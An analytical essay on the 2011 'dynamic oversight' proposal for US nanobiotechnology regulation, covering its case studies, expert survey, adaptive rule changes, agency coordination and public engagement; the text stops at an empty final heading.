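# Dynamic oversight for nanobiotechnology and its lessons for adaptive AI regulation

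## The regulatory problem and the case studies behind the proposal

Dynamic oversight is a proposal for regulating nanobiotechnology in the United States. In *Recommendations for oversight of nanobiotechnology* (2011), Gurumurthy Ramachandran, Susan Wolf and colleagues argued that federal agencies should move between voluntary and enforceable measures, in either direction, as evidence about products came in. They also proposed that a coordinating entity connect the agencies' work and that the public take part in decisions. Ramachandran specializes in environmental health, and Wolf is a professor of law and medicine. Their five co-authors (Jordan Paradise, Jennifer Kuzma, Ralph Hall, Efrosini Kokkoli and Leili Fatehi) worked mostly in law, public policy and chemical engineering. No government enacted the proposal, so the case for it relies on evidence the authors gathered beforehand, mostly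 from older technologies.

### What the agencies had to regulate

Nanoscale technology works with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). At that size, a material may conduct electricity, react or interact with light differently from the same substance in bulk. Nanobiotechnology is nanoscale technology that acts on biological systems, contains biological molecules such as DNA, or imitates living things. Drugs reformulated to cross from the blood into the brain are one example. Even the size limit was unsettled. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began collecting data on nanoscale drug submissions in June 2010, it counted anything under 1,000 nanometres.

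Most nanomaterials on sale at the time were passive, with fixed functions, as in a coating or a paint. Active nanomaterials respond to their surroundings or act on them. One example is a particle that finds a tiny cluster of cancer cells, makes it visible on a scan and then helps radiation destroy it. Toxicologists can test how poisonous a coating's ingredients are, but an active material may also do harm through its interactions inside a body, and the usual tests for chemicals or microbes may miss that harm.

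Several US agencies share oversight of nanobiotechnology. The FDA reviews drugs, medical devices and food. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial chemicals and pesticides. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces workplace standards, with research help from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) oversee experiments that put new genes into people, through a committee whose powers have changed over time. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates engineered crops as possible plant pests. Because nanobiotechnology is a convergent technology, one that combines several fields, a single product can fall under several of these agencies. For example, a nanoparticle that carries a gene into a patient concerns the FDA, the NIH and the EPA, and also OSHA and NIOSH because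 workers make and handle it.

Their tools range from soft to hard. Soft oversight means voluntary data-sharing, codes of conduct, consultation and guidelines. Hard oversight means measures an agency can enforce, such as standards, required testing before sale, fines, moratoria and bans.

By 2011 the agencies had mostly applied existing laws to nanotechnology, an approach Ramachandran and colleagues called "stay-the-course". Their objection was partly legal. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals statute, defined a material by its chemistry, not its physical form, so a nanoscale version could count as the same substance as the bulk one. The Act also exempted low-volume manufacture, even though a small quantity of a nanomaterial may be potent. Under the pesticide statute, the EPA could regulate nanoscale silver only if the maker intended it to kill germs, and some companies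 stopped claiming that it did. OSHA had to prove that any new standard was feasible and addressed a significant health risk, and this burden had brought standard-setting to a "virtual standstill". An EPA programme that asked companies to volunteer data drew a poor response.

Some of these failures had little to do with nanotechnology. The authors acknowledged that the EPA had regulated only a negligible fraction of more than 60,000 ordinary chemicals under the same Act. Congress could have fixed the statute without adopting dynamic oversight. The argument specific to nanobiotechnology is that neither the tests nor the division of labour between agencies was likely to keep up with active and convergent products. The government's position also seemed inconsistent to the authors, because it was promoting nanotechnology as a revolution while treating it as "nothing new" for regulatory purposes.

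Others proposed different responses to the same situation. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called in 2003 for an international moratorium on engineered nanoparticles. In 2008, the legal scholars Gary Marchant, Douglas Sylvester and Kenneth Abbott recommended that government rely on self-regulation in the near term and add rules later. More than 1,000 nano-products were already on the market, and no major public health disaster had followed. The 2011 paper gave this as one reason why the many calls for stronger oversight had had little effect on federal agencies, but a defender of existing law could equally take it as a sign that the law was adequate.

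### Five older technologies

The evidence for the proposal came from a four-year project at the University of Minnesota, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. *The Challenge of Developing Oversight Approaches to Nanobiotechnology* (Paradise, Wolf, Kuzma and colleagues, 2009) described the plan to study how the United States had overseen related technologies in the twentieth century and apply the lessons to nanobiotechnology. The researchers chose five cases, each relevant to a type of emerging nano-product.

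Genetically engineered organisms (GEOs) in the food supply were the parallel for agriculture. Three agencies shared oversight under a 1986 framework that relied on existing laws, and the FDA handled the safety of engineered foods through voluntary consultation. Drugs and medical devices were two more cases, both under the FDA, which had already approved nanoscale medicines such as the cancer drugs Doxil and Abraxane through its ordinary process. The fourth case was workplace chemicals, which OSHA regulates and which is relevant to the people who make and handle nanomaterials. The fifth, gene therapy, attempts to treat disease by repairing or replacing genes, and was the case most concerned with research on human subjects. Wolf, Gupta and Kohlhepp (2009), in *Gene Therapy Oversight*, recount how Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 led to the discovery of six other deaths in gene transfer research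 that nobody had reported to the NIH's oversight committees.

Paradise, Wolf and colleagues (2009) compared the five oversight systems in *Developing U.S. Oversight Strategies for Nanobiotechnology*. They used the legal and historical literature and expert elicitation, a structured survey that turns experts' judgements into numerical scores. Each expert scored one system from 0 to 100 on 28 criteria, which the team had earlier narrowed from 66. Seven criteria covered how the system was developed, including how much say the public had. Fifteen covered its attributes once it was running, one covered how much it had changed, and five covered outcomes: public confidence, research and innovation, health and safety, environmental impact, and the fair distribution of health effects. The workplace survey left out two criteria that did not apply.

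Seventeen experts replied on GEOs (33% of those asked), 15 on drugs (48%), 14 on devices (45%) and 20 on workplace chemicals (74%). Only five replied on gene therapy (19%), too few to include that case in the statistical comparison. Some mean scores for the other four cases follow.

| Criterion | GEOs | Drugs | Devices | Workplace chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 37 | 42 | 41 | 24 |
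| Post-market monitoring | 27 | 57 | 45 | 25 |
| Flexibility | 62 | 50 | 51 | 31 |
| Data requirements and stringency | 53 | 83 | 65 | 37 |
| Public confidence | 54 | 49 | 43 | 41 |

The team treated a mean above 60 as a strength and one below 40 as a weakness. Capacity, which covers an agency's money, staff and expertise, is weak or barely neutral in every column, and after combining the scores with the literature, the team judged it a weakness in all five cases. Post-market monitoring, the tracking of products after they go on sale, scored poorly for GEOs and workplace chemicals. Evidence outside the survey also supports this finding, since few US statutes required anyone to collect data after approval. These are the study's firmest findings, and they underlie the 2011 calls for better-funded agencies and for life-cycle oversight, which follows a product from research and manufacture through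 use to disposal.

The flexibility scores are harder to reconcile with a proposal that depends on flexible rules. GEO oversight scored highest, and the GEO case study, *Evaluating Oversight Systems for Emerging Technologies* (Kuzma, Najmaie and Larson, 2009), found that the experts largely agreed on that score. Yet the system had struggled with engineered insects and animals, which its designers in the 1980s had not provided for, and some of the experts interviewed saw flexibility as an opening for less rigorous review. Paradise and colleagues concluded that flexibility as they had defined it was not quite what a regulator needs. They asked instead for "preparedness for novelty", meaning mechanisms built in from the outset to recognise and respond to changes in the technology.

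### Which features moved together

The team also examined which features of an oversight system go together. For each pair of criteria, they calculated the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. They set the cutoff at r = 0.7, where about half the variation in one score goes with variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49). They then kept only the pairs whose correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.05) in all four of the larger surveys.

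Public input, transparency, financial resources, reliance on empirical evidence, and the treatment of uncertainty formed a cluster. The use of evidence while a system was taking shape had the most links to other features. It rose with public input, transparency and funding in the same period, and with the system's later transparency, use of evidence and ability to deal with uncertainty. Paradise and colleagues thought the mixture important because people usually defend public input as a source of legitimacy, and here it was correlated with features they consider scientific.

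However, no feature of a system's development or operation correlated with any outcome across the four cases. The authors' preferred explanation was that different features produce good results in different systems. They thought it less likely that the features experts value are not the ones that lead to good outcomes. The survey provides little evidence for choosing between these explanations. In the GEO survey alone, Kuzma and colleagues had found that public input during development correlated with health and safety outcomes (r = 0.79). They proposed this as a hypothesis to test on the other cases, but the correlation did not hold across all four.

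The cluster may partly reflect how people fill in surveys. Across 27 of the GEO criteria, industry experts gave an average score of 71 and experts from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) an average of 31, with academics at 43 and government experts at 40. If some respondents mark nearly everything high and others mark nearly everything low, most pairs of criteria will correlate positively, even if the features are unconnected in practice. Kuzma's team found no negative correlations beyond their strict cutoff, which is what such a split would produce. They had chosen not to adjust the scores for differences between raters because they wanted to keep the diversity of opinion. Requiring a pair to recur in four surveys removes most chance results, but not the effect of a scoring habit common to all four groups.

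The samples add to the doubt, because the investigators chose the experts themselves rather than at random. Of the 71 people who replied, 37 were academics and only seven came from NGOs or non-profits, none of them in the workplace group. A score of 50 might mean "neutral" or "I don't know". In *Is It Possible to Determine the Extent to Which Informational Asymmetries...* (2009), a commentary on the GEO study, Terrance Hurley, an economist and member of the project's own working group, raised a further problem with the survey. He pointed out that most experts know only a few parts of a complicated system and may judge the whole by the part they know. He also noted that half the government respondents rated the distribution of health effects as very inequitable and half as very equitable. Kuzma's list shows two government experts, so that is one person on each side. Hurley suggested studying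 the EPA, the FDA and the USDA separately. One of the GEO interviewees similarly complained that the right answer often differed from agency to agency.

Paradise and colleagues made clear that their correlations were between subjective ratings and did not show which feature caused which. Public involvement might improve the use of evidence, or a well-funded agency might be able to afford both. The researchers still suggested that a government wanting one of the five features might improve its chances by putting the other four in place, which is reasonable but only a guess. Ramachandran and colleagues cited the correlations in favour of public engagement, but they also argued, independently of the survey, that citizens in a democracy should have a right to take part in decisions that affect them.

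### Public trust in engineered food

The 2011 paper also cited the GEO case study to support its claim that the FDA's voluntary consultation had "arguably" led to a lack of trust in the oversight of engineered foods. The scores in the table appear to conflict with that claim. Experts rated public confidence higher for GEOs (54) than for drugs (49) or devices (43), even though drugs and devices face mandatory FDA rules and drugs had by far the highest score for data requirements.

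The comparison is weak evidence either way. A different group of people scored each system, and Paradise and colleagues warned that it was "not feasible to draw definitive conclusions" from comparing scores across cases. The GEO scores for public confidence had a standard deviation of 25 among 17 respondents, which implies a standard error of about six points on the mean, more than the gap between GEOs and drugs. Settling the matter would require comparing voluntary and mandatory oversight of the same foods, and none of the five cases allows that.

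The GEO study gives the claim some support, though less than the 2011 wording suggests. All three industry experts and both government experts gave confidence scores of 70 or more, while the NGO experts and most academics gave lower ones. No criterion correlated with public confidence at the strict cutoff. After several experts said in interviews that mandatory regulation promotes confidence, Kuzma and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a looser threshold (p < 0.05) and found that confidence correlated positively with public input, data requirements and incentives for compliance. They described this as a way of generating hypotheses. It is a poor way of testing them, because the threshold was loosened to look for a link that interviewees had just described. The 28 criteria also didn't include whether a system was voluntary, so stringent data requirements had to serve as a proxy for mandatory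 regulation.

The interviews point more directly to the FDA. Several of the 11 experts said that the patchwork of agencies and the voluntary process had hurt public confidence. Others described the American public as favourable to technology, or simply apathetic. Opinion polls were also inconclusive. In surveys by the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, opposition to engineered foods fell from 58% in 2001 to 47% in 2004. In another poll, 71% of consumers were very or somewhat confident in the government's regulation of food safety, including the safety of engineered foods. Kuzma's team concluded that public confidence in GEO oversight was at best "mixed or neutral". The study therefore shows that some well-placed observers blamed the voluntary process for a loss of trust, but it did not measure that loss.

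GEO oversight was also not entirely voluntary. The EPA demanded extensive data on crops engineered to produce their own pesticides, and the USDA required some data before it would clear a plant for general growing, so the experts were scoring a mixed system. The European Union had a more precautionary system, with compulsory labelling of products containing more than 0.9% engineered ingredients, and met greater public resistance than the United States did. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that mandatory oversight earns trust, although the resistance may have led to the strict rules rather than resulted from them. Tracking public opinion in several countries before and after their rules changed could help separate the two explanations, but all five of the project's cases were American.

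## How rules would tighten or loosen as evidence arrives

Ramachandran and colleagues started from the usual course of regulation. Someone detects a possible problem, and an agency gathers data and assesses the risk. The agency then negotiates with companies and other interested parties over how to evaluate the material and what limits to set, and finally issues guidance or a regulation. Dynamic oversight turns this sequence into a loop. After acting, the agency would review the results with the coordinating entity and the public, looking at new toxicity data and any signs that the rules were failing. It could then tighten or relax its measures, and could combine soft and hard measures at any point.

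The authors wrote that, in practice, oversight tends to move from soft to hard, with little chance of going back. They thought a new technology could justify either starting point. A voluntary start costs little, but it may not produce enough information to reveal a serious problem, and careless companies can take advantage of it. A strict start, such as a moratorium or rigorous tests before sale, is a reasonable precaution when regulators know little, and it can force companies to produce data. If the data show that a material is fairly safe, regulators need a way to relax the rules. Managers of natural resources had already used similar feedback loops since the 1990s.

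### Tightening: workplace exposure

The authors' example of tightening begins with NIOSH, which cannot issue rules itself. It was working with companies that volunteered to measure workers' exposure to nanoparticles and test equipment to reduce it, and was also promoting guidelines for safe handling.

The findings could later gain legal force through the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, OSHA must show that a hazard is recognized, and it can use NIOSH publications, peer-reviewed research, industry guidelines and voluntary codes as evidence. In 2011 there was still too little scientific evidence on engineered nanoparticles to do this. The authors expected NIOSH's data to make the clause usable in the near future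 and, much later, to support exposure limits based on measured risk. The clause was attractive because OSHA could begin enforcement without first completing a new standard, a process that had almost stopped.

NIOSH made progress on its part. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012), a review of voluntary schemes, reported that NIOSH had developed recommended exposure levels for carbon nanotubes and titanium dioxide, though these were still voluntary. This route also gives companies a reason to withhold their measurements, because sharing them helps build a case that OSHA could later use against them. Ramachandran and colleagues wanted the programme to cover toxicity as well as exposure, which would give companies more to lose by sharing data.

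### Loosening: gene therapy

As an example of rules loosening, the authors cited the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which the NIH set up in 1974 to advise on research that alters or combines DNA. At first, NIH-funded laboratories had to follow strict guidance based on principles from a scientific conference at Asilomar. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* recounts how the NIH relaxed this guidance as it came to understand the risks better, and exempted some experiments from review. By 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe and the RAC had less to do, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The committee then took on a new subject, the transfer of genes into people, and strict review began again.

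*Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a first-hand account of the first such trial, gives an idea of how strict it was. In October 1988 the NIH director refused to proceed on the committee's split vote and asked for unanimity. The researchers supplied more data, and in December the committee voted 13–0 in favour, with one abstention. A lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin then delayed the trial for several months, and the team treated its first patient in May 1989.

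*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) traces what followed. From 1995 the NIH and the FDA jointly decided which trials needed the RAC's review. Scrutiny increased after Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999. In 2013 an Institute of Medicine committee chaired by Gostin recommended that the RAC review only truly novel proposals, and the NIH adopted this approach in 2016. A trial then needed review if it posed an unknown risk, relied on preclinical data from a model of unknown value, or delivered genes by a method whose toxic effects were little known. The NIH director could also refer trials that raised significant scientific, societal or ethical concerns. Only about 1% of trials needed review under these rules.

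In 2019 the NIH stopped sending individual trials to the RAC and created a successor, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), to discuss emerging biotechnologies in general. NExTRAC's work on gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through successive generations of a species, led to changes in the NIH's research guidelines. But in May 2025 its members learned that the government was closing the panel as part of an efficiency drive. It met for the last time on September 29, 2025. The NIH director said that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what these were.

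The early relaxation of laboratory rules and the 2016 criteria both followed better knowledge of the risks, as dynamic oversight would require. But the stated reason for closing NExTRAC was efficiency, not better knowledge of the risks. Making rules easier to loosen also makes it easier to loosen them for reasons unrelated to evidence.

The RAC is also an imperfect example of a move to soft oversight, because researchers still need FDA authorisation and approval from local ethics and biosafety boards before they test a gene therapy in people. The NIH mainly removed an extra layer of review, but this also removed a public forum for ethical questions, which the FDA has no power to consider. Finch and Gostin were responding to an article in which Cargill used the case of animal-to-human transplants to argue that the 2019 changes left such questions without adequate attention.

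### Where the evidence would come from

The loop depends on data, and agencies were short of it. OSHA lacked the budget to study the risks it had to prove. The FDA could demand safety data on drugs and devices but had often failed to get enough detail. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore wanted companies and agencies to share the work of producing and evaluating data. They also proposed that all parties agree on standard test procedures and that the coordinating entity, or part of it, check the results, because people might not trust a manufacturer's tests of its own product.

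They also recommended tiered testing, in which regulators sort materials by likely exposure and toxicity and concentrate the expensive tests on the most hazardous. Conventional full testing cost about $5 million per chemical. In 2009 Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar had estimated that a tiered approach might reduce the total cost by 35–40%, to an average of $3–3.25 million per chemical. The federal government could not have paid for all the testing alone. The president's 2012 budget proposed $123 million for all research on the health and safety of nanotechnology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nanogovernance* (2011). Even if the government had spent all of it on testing, it would have paid for only about 25 materials with full testing or about 40 with tiered testing.

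The saving depends on early tests that reliably identify dangerous materials. Active nanomaterials are the hardest to screen because they may behave differently in different parts of the body or the environment. Under the proposal, uncertainty about this behaviour would help determine a material's tier, so more of the active materials would go to full testing and the saving would shrink.

Agencies also needed to agree on what counted as a nanomaterial. The FDA's upper size limit was 1,000 nanometres, while the EPA's was 100. A low limit could exclude larger particles that behave in unusual ways, but a high one includes many ordinary products. Ramachandran and colleagues wanted the FDA to write its own definition and to specify how reviewers should assess a product's size, novel features and interactions with the body.

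### The EPA's voluntary programme

The EPA had already tried a voluntary approach. It launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, two and a half years after the first public meeting about it. Companies could join a basic programme by submitting data they already had, or an in-depth programme by helping to develop new data. The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. The *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) lists submissions from 29 companies and associations, covering 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to join the in-depth programme. Abbott and colleagues give final totals of 31 companies and 132 materials in the basic programme, and still only four companies in the in-depth programme.

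Nearly two-thirds of the chemicals that form the basis of commercial nanomaterials went unreported. The gap was larger for individual nanomaterials, since one chemical can be the basis of several. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) noted that the submissions covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production. Many submissions also lacked data on exposure or hazards.

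Abbott and colleagues drew on accounts from industry and government to explain the low turnout. Many companies saw little benefit in taking part and worried about attracting attention from regulators, activists and journalists. Some were unsure whether their products met the programme's definition of nanotechnology, and others did not want the label. The EPA did not know which companies handled nanomaterials, so it could not approach them all.

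The EPA nevertheless described the interim results as "successful", while admitting that many of the gaps in safety data remained. An advisory committee had suggested in 2005 that the agency judge a voluntary programme partly by participation rates and data quality. But the criteria, as the EPA reported them, included no minimum figure, so the agency could call the programme a success and still say it might need to compel reporting.

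When the EPA began to require a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product, 12 producers formed a consortium, and in April 2011 they proposed a joint programme to test a representative set of materials. They did this partly to cut costs, and in 2012 it was too early to judge the results. Still, the binding requirement gave companies a reason to cooperate that the voluntary programme had not.

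### The case for starting soft

In 2008, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott proposed a gradual approach that would begin with self-regulation. Government would add rules through an open and participatory process as the public became familiar with nanotechnology. *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009) gives some of their reasons. Congress may not revisit a statute for decades, and lawsuits and compulsory analyses slow agency rulemaking, so rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date. They also objected to rules that single out nanotechnology without evidence that it is riskier than the alternatives. In 2006, dozens of Germans complained of breathing problems after using a bathroom cleaner called "Magic Nano", and activists called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Public concern faded when the German government announced that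 the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, although the injuries were the same.

This objection applies to some of the 2011 recommendations. Ramachandran and colleagues wanted the FDA to require full approval for a nanoscale version of an existing drug instead of allowing the shorter route for generics. By the reasoning of Marchant and colleagues, the FDA should first have evidence that the nanoscale version is more dangerous. Such evidence existed for some materials. Bloomberg Law cited research in which nanoscale copper oxide was up to 50 times as toxic as the bulk form to algae, yeast and some other organisms. That research is weak evidence about drugs, but the shorter route relies on safety data from the original product, and those data may not hold when particle size changes. The 2011 recommendation is therefore reasonable for drugs, though it does not justify treating all nanomaterials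 as suspect.

Both groups expected oversight to change over time, and Marchant and colleagues agreed that public trust required an active role for government. The groups disagreed mainly about how much to rely on voluntary measures in the early years. The 2012 review by Abbott, Marchant and Corley raises a problem for the gradual approach, which Abbott and Marchant had themselves proposed. The three examined 11 schemes, including the EPA's, and found that none made significant provision for monitoring or offered strong incentives to comply. For example, people had downloaded a risk-assessment framework by DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense about 10,000 times by March 2011, but there was little public information about whether companies used it.

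The review examined how the schemes worked but did not assess whether they made products safer. Some companies may have improved their practices without anyone recording it. Abbott and colleagues still urged governments to strengthen soft law, which they considered necessary because traditional regulation alone could not keep up. But a regulator that starts with unmonitored schemes will have little basis for deciding when to replace them.

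### What would trigger a change

The 2011 paper has the same weakness. It sets no threshold of evidence for tightening or loosening a rule and no deadline for reviewing one, and it does not specify who must act if the parties disagree. New information "will guide the next steps", and agencies and stakeholders would negotiate the rest. The authors also chose not to work through the problems of administrative law. This omission matters most for loosening, because an agency generally has to repeat rulemaking to repeal a binding regulation, so returning to soft oversight could take as long as adopting the binding rule did.

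Another difficulty is that the evidence may never come. The EPA's programme failed because companies did not supply data, and a loop that waits for proof of harm would leave the rules unchanged if that happened again. The paper's proposal that companies share the burden of testing would help, but only once that duty was binding.

Other sources offer more specific mechanisms. Marchant and colleagues suggested that nanotechnology rules include an expiry date or a compulsory independent review at regular intervals. The RAC's 2016 criteria made gaps in knowledge a reason for closer scrutiny, so regulators did not have to wait for signs of harm. In August 2010 the EPA allowed the Swiss company HeiQ to sell a silver-based preservative for textiles on condition that the company carry out further studies of its toxicity and its fate in the environment.

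### Later changes in US law

The EPA moved slowly from voluntary to compulsory reporting. It sent a proposed rule to the White House budget office in November 2010 and issued the final version, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), more than six years later. After a three-month delay, the rule took effect in August 2017, more than nine years after the voluntary programme began. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Issues New Reporting Rule for Nanoscale Materials* (2017), the EPA had never before used the Toxic Substances Control Act to require health and safety data on nanoscale materials. The 2011 paper cannot have prompted the rule, because the EPA had drafted its proposal before the paper came out.

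The rule was still in the federal code in August 2026. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*, report 90 notifications in total by May 2025, with only one in the latest reporting year. This is fewer than the 132 materials in the voluntary programme, but the schemes had different terms, so the totals are not directly comparable. The low number could mean that few products qualified or that some companies failed to report.

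Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on the risk of each new chemical before it goes on sale, and it can order companies to run tests without first writing a regulation. These changes move partway towards the shared burden of proof that Ramachandran and colleagues wanted. But pressure for reform predated their paper, which mentions congressional hearings and a set of principles from 13 state environmental agencies.

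The FDA made its changes mostly through guidance, which does not bind companies. In a 2011 draft, it advised them to consider whether a product had nanoscale dimensions or effects that came from its size. Bloomberg Law called the draft "extremely general" and noted that it did not explain how nanomaterials would affect the requirements for a product. The FDA finalised this guidance in 2014 and issued more detailed advice on drugs containing nanomaterials in 2022. The new advice supplemented the agency's mandatory approval process, which still applied to drugs.

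Hard rules can also stall after an agency adopts them. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that a court has ordered the EPA to complete ten chemical risk evaluations by the end of 2026. *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule* (2026) gave companies another year, until May 2027, to submit health and safety studies on 16 chemicals. Both delays slow the supply of evidence under TSCA, the statute that governs many nanomaterials, though neither is specific to them.

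## Who would decide: the coordinating body and the public

Under dynamic oversight, agencies would negotiate each rule change with a coordinating entity and the public. Ramachandran and colleagues thought that agencies working separately could not do this for convergent products. The gene-carrying nanoparticle, which concerns five agencies, shows where gaps in oversight can arise between them.

### One product, five agencies

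In 2011, the FDA, the NIH's advisory committee and a local ethics board could all review a trial of the gene carrier. But the federal rules on research with human subjects deal only with the participants, not with laboratory workers who might inhale the particles, relatives who might be exposed to particles a patient sheds, or the environment.

Other agencies cover part of this. OSHA's general standards apply to the laboratory, and NIOSH advises on safe handling. Environmental protection is weaker, according to *Recommendations for Nanomedicine Human Subjects Research Oversight* (Fatehi, Wolf and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by a group that included several of the 2011 authors. Approving a clinical trial is a federal action that requires environmental review, but almost all medical products are exempt. One exemption covers drugs whose expected concentration in the environment is below one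 part per billion. That limit may be too high for nanomaterials, which can be more reactive than ordinary substances.

The FDA protects companies' confidential data, so it sometimes could not tell the NIH's committee, which met in public, about risks and injuries in gene therapy trials. Ramachandran and colleagues wanted confidentiality agreements that would let agencies and outside parties share such data. Life-cycle oversight depends on this sharing because the agency that approves a medical product does not oversee the factory air or the waste.

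The gap in oversight was wider for products that involved no gene transfer than for gene therapy. Fatehi and colleagues described research with engineered DNA as an area where reviewers already considered patients, workers and the environment together. Local biosafety committees had to examine the wider risks of each trial, in addition to the ethics board's review. The committees' guidance covered the DNA but not the nanoparticle, and a nanoparticle carrying an ordinary cancer drug might not go to a biosafety committee at all.

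### Ways to connect the agencies

The 2011 paper lists several coordination models that the government could combine. The strongest is a body within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), or modelled on it, with legal authority to make agencies work together. The government could build this body from a committee of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across about 25 departments and agencies. The committee would need to add members from industry, universities, NGOs and the public.

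A second model is an advisory committee that includes outside experts and interested groups. Agencies could also sign agreements setting out who does what. Another possibility is a legal duty like the one in the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes all federal agencies consider the environmental effects of their major actions. The loosest model is voluntary information sharing, perhaps through a new NNI subgroup.

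Ramachandran and colleagues called for more research on the advantages of each model, but they also set two requirements that rule some out. The coordinating body had to be able to make regulatory agencies take part, and its members had to include citizen groups, social scientists and NGO experts as well as government and industry. They criticised a 2009 Senate bill because it would have created OSTP subgroups for safety research and public engagement, but no body to coordinate oversight. By the same standard, voluntary exchange and agreements between agencies are too weak. An environmental-style duty would bind the agencies but give them nowhere to settle disagreements. The remaining options are the White House body and an advisory committee with extra legal powers.

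Even the White House body would have limited power. The paper says it should be able to require agencies to participate, but doesn't say it could overrule them. If the FDA and the EPA disagreed about the gene carrier, each could still act under its own statute. The paper also acknowledges that new bodies and powers might require legislation or executive orders.

Davies (2009) proposed a much larger reorganisation in *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*. J. Clarence Davies, a political scientist who had co-written the plan that created the EPA, suggested a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection that would absorb the EPA, OSHA, NIOSH, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and two science agencies, the US Geological Survey and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. He wanted research and monitoring to outweigh regulation in the new department, partly because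 good scientists prefer to work for science agencies. He also thought that small regulators were easy targets for cuts and had no staff to spare for new problems. He acknowledged that a large department might be slow and rigid, and suggested giving its parts considerable independence.

The merger would have combined three of the five agencies concerned with the gene carrier but left out the FDA and the NIH, so patient safety would still have been separate from worker safety and environmental protection. Davies expected many of his changes to take a decade or more and offered them as a starting point for discussion. Ramachandran and colleagues cited his plan in support of stronger coordination, but their own proposal kept the existing agencies.

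They also opposed a special nanotechnology centre within the FDA for drugs, biological products and medical devices. They worried mainly that it would cut nanotechnology reviewers off from colleagues who handled similar products. It might also encourage "forum shopping", in which companies try to steer a product towards the most favourable reviewers. The FDA already had substantial powers to regulate these products both before and after they went on sale.

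The FDA's existing divisions also caused problems. The agency classifies a product that combines a drug and a device by its "primary mode of action", which can be hard to identify. Fatehi and colleagues gave the example of a hollow particle that breaks open under infrared light and releases a cancer drug. It works mechanically when it opens and chemically when the drug acts. A nanotechnology centre would have added another boundary to argue over. The 2011 paper favoured closer collaboration between the FDA's existing centres instead.

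### Two ways in for the public

Under dynamic oversight, some citizens would sit on the coordinating entity and help set the first agenda for research and regulation. Many more would join a public dialogue while agencies set goals and collected information, and the results would go to the entity for its next round of decisions. The public would help negotiate who should produce safety data, where to set limits, and how to balance innovation against caution. These questions involve values as well as science, since a patient with no other treatment might accept a risk from the gene carrier that a laboratory worker would refuse.

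For this dialogue, Ramachandran and colleagues preferred methods such as the consensus conference, in which a group of ordinary citizens studies a subject, questions experts and writes joint conclusions. Most people knew very little about nanotechnology, and the usual public meeting, where audience members get a minute each to comment, gives them no time to learn about it or discuss it with others. Ramachandran and colleagues expected citizens to contribute knowledge that experts lacked, and thought that taking part might increase trust and reduce conflict. They said the goal was not necessarily to persuade people to accept a product.

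The United States had already tried this approach with the National Citizens' Technology Forum, its first nationwide consensus conference, which considered nanotechnology and human enhancement. The 2011 paper reports some indication that the forum's conclusions had reached Congress and were being considered in proposed legislation, which had not passed. However, the organisers had not designed the forum to inform decisions, so no agency had to use its conclusions or explain why it hadn't used them. Ramachandran and colleagues hoped to avoid this by tying each public dialogue to the next round of rule-making.

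They also discussed three criticisms of public engagement: that it has little influence on policy, that citizens cannot contribute well without detailed knowledge, and that vocal activists dominate it. They replied generally that careful planning can solve some of the practical problems, and that the main barriers are a lack of political will and money. This reply is strongest against the second criticism, because a consensus conference gives people time and access to experts.

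The authors respond less fully to the worry about activists. They wanted to hear from a wide range of interests, including start-ups, foreign manufacturers and citizens who belong to no organised group. But they did not explain how to choose the participants, which matters because activists would find it harder to dominate a randomly selected panel than a meeting open to anyone. They mentioned that disruption by protesters in France had led to a ban on the public attending debates on nanotechnology.

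The paper promises the public "a central decision-making role" but doesn't specify what power this would involve. It doesn't say how many seats citizens would have on the coordinating entity, whether the entity would vote, or whether citizens could block a decision. Agencies also wouldn't have to respond in writing to the public's conclusions. Federal agencies already have to invite and consider comments on most proposed regulations, so the dialogue could end up as a better-informed version of the existing process. Requiring agencies to respond with reasons would have been a modest way to prevent this. Without that requirement, the public's influence would depend on the political will that the paper said was missing.

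The process would also demand a lot of government, which would have to settle conflicts between companies, campaigners and citizens in a way the public saw as legitimate. Scientific expertise would not be enough, and many agencies were short of even that. Davies reported that more than half the products in one inventory of nanotechnology goods fell under the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission had spent only $20,000 on nanotechnology, all on a literature search. An agency with so little money could hardly take part in repeated rounds of deliberation. Companies could pay staff to attend every round, which would give them an advantage over citizens with the same number of seats.

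### What the government did after 2011

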